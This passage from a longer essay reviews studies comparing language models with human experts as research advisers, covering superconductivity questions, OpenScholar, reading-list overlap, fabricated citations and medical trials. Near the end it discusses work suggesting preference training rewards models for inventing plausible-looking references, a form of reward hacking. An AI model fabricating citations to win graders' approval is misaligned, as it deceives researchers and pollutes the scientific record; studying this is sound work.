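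In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could be that adviser. The team, mainly from Google and universities including Cornell, later published the study in *PNAS*. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions. Some have an agreed answer, such as at what chemical composition a particular change in electron behaviour occurs in one cuprate. Others are still in dispute, such as what evidence supports a quantum critical point, a phase transition at absolute zero that might explain much of cuprates' behaviour.

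Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web, while the other two worked from a fixed library. To build the library, the team collected the papers cited in 15 review articles that the specialists recommended, added 28 newer papers, and kept the 1,726 that reported experiments.

One of the library systems was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents the user uploads. The team built the other using retrieval-augmented generation. This system splits the papers into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, it finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's, and a language model writes an answer from those passages.

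The specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They scored each answer 2 (good), 1 (acceptable) or 0 (bad) on four criteria: balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and support from evidence. NotebookLM had the highest average for balance, completeness and evidence. The custom system came second overall (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*).

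The specialists were surprised by how competent many answers were. All six systems handled the question about composition well. For the question about the quantum critical point, the panel had listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should include, but even the best answers covered only a few. Some of the missing evidence was in the library, in papers that never mention a quantum critical point. A specialist knows that this evidence is relevant, but a search for similar text can easily miss it.

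NotebookLM made several other typical errors in its answer about how electrons pair up in cuprates. It presented an early claim about one group of cuprates without mentioning that later papers, also in its library, had overturned it. It credited a finding about the pairing to neutron scattering, which cannot measure that property. Two of its references were not about cuprates. The web-based systems often cited popular articles and presented speculation as accepted fact. The two systems that regularly supplied figures could not reason from the data in them.

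### Whether the selected library explains the result

Guo and colleagues conclude that limiting a system to selected papers improves its answers. This is plausible, because a system can't cite a bad web page that it can't access. But their statistics support the conclusion much better for NotebookLM than for the custom system, which had the same papers.

The paper gives a p-value for the difference between NotebookLM and each other system. Every system answered the same graded questions, so a smaller p-value should mean a larger gap, and the gaps imply a rough ranking. The last column uses a second set of p-values, which compare the custom system with the rest.

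| Criterion | Implied ranking, best first | Custom system against the web-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | NotebookLM, custom, Gemini, ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude | Better than Perplexity and Claude |
| Completeness | NotebookLM, Gemini, custom, Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude | No clear difference from any |
| Evidence | NotebookLM, Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT (about equal), custom, Claude | Worse than Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT, better than Claude |

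Three systems that searched the open web appear to have supported their answers better than a custom system limited to the experts' library. The library apparently didn't help the custom system much because it couldn't find the right passages. Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker written answers to its simple search method.

NotebookLM's instructions also gave it an advantage. The team told it to summarise the major points of view, prefer experimental sources and give numerical results as examples, and the specialists then graded it on balance and evidence. The web-based systems apparently received only the question and a request for experimental references, links and a concise answer. Giving Gemini the same instructions as NotebookLM would have shown how much of the difference came from the library.

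Google makes NotebookLM and employs many of the study's authors. The specialists did not see the systems' names, but a grader might have learned to recognise NotebookLM's answers by their distinctive layout, which numbered the perspectives.

Nobody graded an expert's own answers by the same criteria, so the scores show how good the specialists thought the systems' answers were but not how much worse they were than an expert's advice. Guo and colleagues write that the systems "fall significantly short" of world experts, which is very probably true of models from late 2024. But the list of ten kinds of evidence is a demanding standard, because a panel drew it up with no limit on length, while the systems had to be concise. A single specialist answering an email might also leave out half of the list.

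All six systems are now two years old. While the team was writing the paper, several specialists noticed that newer versions handled text better, though these still seemed unable to find the right figures. Some specialists also got better answers by asking follow-up questions, which the test did not allow.

### Experts' answers graded alongside a model's

Asai, He and colleagues (2024) graded experts' answers as well as the model's in *OpenScholar*. OpenScholar is a harness that answers questions about the scientific literature. It searches 45 million papers, drafts an answer, criticises the draft, searches again if something is missing and checks that its statements have citations. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced the study's publication in *Nature* in February 2026.

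Twelve doctoral students and postdocs in computer science, physics and biomedicine wrote answers to 108 questions in their own fields, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen researchers with the same qualifications, including those twelve, then compared each answer with a model's. Nobody judged answers to their own questions. The table shows which answer they preferred and how often they rated each kind of answer useful.

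| Model | Preferred the model | Tie | Preferred the expert | Model's answers rated useful | Experts' answers rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 14% | 54% | 70% | 84% |
| OpenScholar with a small model | 51% | 12% | 37% | 72% | 63% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% | 80% | 58% |

The same language model did worse than the experts when it had no search tool and comfortably better when it had one. Sceptics who found ChatGPT's literature advice poor in 2024 were therefore right about that version, but they would have changed their minds if they had used it with better software around the model.

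In the last column, evaluators rated 84% of the experts' answers useful beside GPT-4o's answers but only 58% beside OpenScholar's fuller ones, although the experts' answers should have been equally useful in every row. Different evaluators may account for part of the gap, but the most likely reason is that a short answer looks worse next to a thorough one. Ratings of this kind therefore depend on what else the grader has just read. The superconductivity specialists graded models only against other models, so the scores they gave could have been quite different if expert answers had been included.

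Length was not the main reason evaluators preferred OpenScholar's answers. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that these answers averaged 1,447 or 706 words, depending on the version, and the experts' averaged 424. Because people tend to trust longer answers more, Asai and colleagues cut OpenScholar's answers to 50 of the questions to about 333 words. The evaluators still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers.

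But the answer evaluators prefer is not necessarily more accurate. They spent about five minutes on each pair, far too little time to open the cited papers. In a sample of 59 written explanations for their choices, 29% mentioned how much the answer covered and only 9% mentioned its citations. Evaluators preferred the GPT-4o version more often, even though its citations were apparently worse than the small model's. On an automatic measure of how well the citations supported the text, the GPT-4o version scored 37.5 out of 100 for this set of questions and the small model scored 42.8.

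A reader who wants an overview of a field may reasonably value coverage most, and these preferences are good evidence for that purpose. They are much weaker evidence that a particular sentence in the answer is true. Nature Asia (2026) reports that, according to the developers, such systems cannot fully automate summarising the literature.

Language models are even less suitable than hurried experts for judging model answers against expert ones. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers and two newer models rated 32 one-page research plans, three-quarters of which were written by models from mid-2025. The human reviewers rated the AI and human plans similarly, but the model reviewers rated the AI plans about one point higher out of five. The plans carried no names, but the human reviewers correctly identified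 the AI plans every time, so the review wasn't blind in practice.

### Reading lists that hardly overlap

The widely repeated figure that models and physicists choose almost entirely different papers comes from the companion study, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026). The study used eight real research projects, each led by a graduate student or postdoc who works on the topic. Each project leader searched the literature and listed up to 50 of the most important papers. Students who did not know the project then gave three systems from mid-2025 the same short description of it and asked for references, and the project leader marked the irrelevant ones.

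| | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| References suggested | 219 | 157 | 325 |
| Also on the experts' lists | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Overlap, as a share of the combined list | 4.3% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Share of the experts' 194 papers found | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Suggestions that were relevant | 62% | 87% | 52% |

The reported overlap of under 6% is a share of both lists combined. It is lower than most readers would expect because each paper that only one side chose reduces it. Hell and colleagues also counted a paper as shared only if the expert and the model put it in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". The true overlap is therefore probably somewhat higher, though still small.

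The experts judged 87% of Deep Research's suggestions relevant, although most of those were not on their own lists, so low overlap does not mean that a model chose badly. Gemini suggested twice as many papers, and the experts judged nearly half of them irrelevant. The experts knew that the suggestions came from AI, and they were judging relevance, which is a much lower standard than being among the most important papers for a project.

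The models' omissions are a more serious problem, as even the best model missed 91% of the papers that the experts had picked. Hell and colleagues noticed that the models stuck closely to a project's keywords, while the experts also chose foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields. NotebookLM similarly missed evidence in papers that did not use the right phrase.

But the study didn't ask a second expert to make a list for the same project. The models' 9% would be very poor if two experts shared 60% of their choices, but unremarkable if they shared only 15%. When Zhong and colleagues compared research ideas, they measured how often human papers matched one another and found that this rate was low too. Getting a second expert's list here would take a few days of work per project.

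Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, question whether human reference lists should be the standard. They had a language model rate the relevance of the references in 250 computer science papers. It rated 51% of the human authors' choices at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the best automatic systems. The human authors were also 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a direct collaborator, though such citations made up only about 5% of their references.

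The result depends heavily on the judge, which saw only the title and abstract of each cited paper. Authors have to cite the software and standard methods they used, but those papers would look irrelevant to this judge. Sahu and colleagues accept that many of these citations are defensible. The automatic systems also choose papers by comparing texts, so the judge may favour them for finding similar texts, which is what they do best. Sahu and colleagues' evidence shows that human lists include more than the papers closest to the topic, but some of the extra papers are ones that an expert would add.

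A model's search is a good supplement to an expert's because it finds different relevant papers. Using it instead of an expert's search is risky, especially when checking whether an idea is new, because the paper that already contains the idea may describe it in different words.

### References that do not exist

Language models sometimes recommend papers that do not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each cited title in two large databases and, if that failed, in Google Scholar.

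A search for cited references always misses some real ones because of misprints or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of references not found before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. If the trends continued until December, the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

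The figure of 146,932 fake references is a statistical estimate, and nobody has a list of the individual fakes. The link with AI is well supported, because the excess was higher in papers whose wording suggested that a model had helped to write them. Most of the affected papers had only a few fake references among many real ones. Their authors seem to have accepted a model's suggestions without opening every paper, which would make each fake reference a false acceptance that reached the public record. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the unmatched references remained after peer review.

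A second audit, published in *The Lancet* and led by Maxim Topaz, a health-AI researcher at Columbia University, found a much lower rate. It covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 by early 2026, according to *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), an interview with Topaz in the Chinese press. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, with about 51 references per paper, implies nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times Topaz's early 2026 figure. The main reason is probably that Topaz's team flagged individual references as fabricated, which requires stricter evidence than counting unexplained failures. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but both audits found a steep rise.

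Topaz started the audit after nearly publishing a fake reference himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references because he knew the risk, but he missed a fake one the chatbot had inserted. The journal's editor caught it.

Newer models give much more accurate references when they can search. Hell and colleagues repeated one of their eight projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 in July 2026. All 40 of its references that were not on the expert's list were real and correct in every detail. Of the mid-2025 models' references, 33% were fully correct, 64% were real papers with a mistake in the title, author or another detail, and 3% did not exist. But the new model found 4 of the expert's 14 papers, no more than GPT-4o had.

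Without search, even recent models often invent references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it from memory. The researchers could not find the paper named in 55% of all responses, or in 35% of those from the five models released in 2026. Only 15% of all responses, and 32% of those from the 2026 models, were correct in every detail. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in 55% of its responses.

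Claude Opus 4.8 invented a reference in 10% of its responses, the lowest rate of any model, mainly because it declined to answer 52% of the time. Of the references it supplied, 21% were fabricated. Declining is still the right response when a model can't identify a real reference. The test was also unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a fabrication from a published paper, so there may have been no obvious real paper to put in its place.

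Models also often named a real paper and its first author correctly but made up the other authors. This error is easier to miss, because someone who searches for the title will find the paper and may assume that the rest of the reference is right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers nearly as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but got the authors right for only 29% of them, compared with 79% for Opus.

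Training a model to search may lead it to give more fake references when it can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares open-weight models on research mathematics without internet access. Models from 2026 cited far more than their 2025 predecessors and gave more fake references per answer. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing sources, so the models keep citing when the tools are missing.

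*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests a related cause. An evaluator who doesn't look up a citation can't tell a fake one from a real one, so training on people's preferences rewards both equally. If this is right, models should invent more references after such training than before it, even on equally hard questions. Wen and colleagues found the same mechanism in their experiment on persuasive wrong answers.

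Citations of nonexistent papers are the easiest kind of bad advice to eliminate, because checking whether a paper exists takes seconds. Neither audit tested whether the real papers supported the claims that cited them. Checking that requires a reader who knows the subject. First Proof's referees, for example, found that models had credited theorems to papers that did not contain them.

### Medical advice with and without a user

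Medicine has better comparisons than physics because its researchers routinely run randomised trials, but early tests only gave models an exam. In *Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics*, a 2023 study, GPT-4 scored higher on average than professional medical physicists on new multiple-choice questions, whose answers it could not have memorised. However, an exam question already contains all the relevant facts, while a patient has to work out which ones to mention.

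In an Oxford trial led by Andrew Bean, about 1,300 people in Britain read descriptions of medical situations and had to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.

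The models could provide the information participants needed, but participants did not benefit from much of it. Some left out important symptoms. In other conversations, the model mentioned the right condition, but the participant did not include it in the final answer. Testing the models without users would therefore have greatly overestimated their benefit.

Doctors can describe a case properly, but they may not take good advice. In a 2024 American trial led by Ethan Goh of Stanford, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among those with access to GPT-4 and 74% among those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had written, scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors probably rejected or never obtained many right answers, so their a in the acceptance formula was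 too low. They may also have used the model like a search engine instead of giving it the whole case.

The models in both trials are long out of date. Newer ones may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, which would help the public in particular. The trials used written cases, so they do not show what happens to real patients. They do show that a model's accuracy when tested alone can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a person using it, and that either too much trust in the model or too little can cause the difference.

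A physicist new to a field is in a similar position to the Oxford participants. Someone who doesn't know that the sample's composition matters won't mention it, and the model may then answer a slightly different question. The superconductivity test could not reveal this problem because specialists wrote all the questions.

### A fair comparison in mathematics or physics

A fair test would give the same questions to models and to experts who had not written them. It could start with the 67 superconductivity questions, which specialists from outside the panel could answer under realistic conditions, such as an hour per question and full access to the literature. It should also include questions from newcomers in their own words, since newcomers need advice most.

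The research plans showed that hiding the names is not enough to make grading blind, so the organisers would also have to give all the answers one style, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas, and a similar length. Graders should guess which answers came from a model, so that the organisers can check whether suspecting a model affected the marks. Graders would also need hours rather than minutes per answer, including time to open the cited papers.

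The test also needs a standard of truth independent of the graders' taste. Mathematics can use proofs, and physics can use results that are known but not yet published. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes a test of this kind, in which models predicted the outcomes of experiments better than neuroscientists did. The models were also right more often when they were more confident. However, predicting results is only part of advising a researcher, who may also need to know which experiment to run.

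Testing both experts and a model would give the experts' error rate, which is missing from nearly all discussions of whether to trust a model. The test would need many questions. If experts were right 90% of the time and a model 80%, a test with 67 questions would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the difference, so it might well fail to detect the 10-point gap.

Even accurate error rates would not settle whom to ask, because advisers also differ in how easily people notice their mistakes. Let w be the share of an adviser's answers that are wrong and b, as before, the chance that the user accepts a wrong one. Let C be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and k the extra cost of asking the expert. The expert is worth asking if

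(w_model × b_model − w_expert × b_expert) × C > k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of the model's answers are wrong and 12% of the expert's. The user accepts 90% of the model's wrong answers, because they sound as confident as the right ones, but only half of the expert's wrong answers, because the expert often admits to being unsure. The model is right more often, yet it leaves the user with a wrong belief 7.2% of the time, compared with 6% for the expert.

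The expert's error rate is 1.2 percentage points lower than the model's, so if asking the expert takes two extra hours, it saves time on average only when a mistake would waste more than about 167 hours of work. A bad reading suggestion wastes a few minutes, so asking the model is the better choice. A false lemma at the start of a doctoral thesis might waste a year, or roughly 2,000 hours, in which case spending the two extra hours would save 24 hours of work on average.
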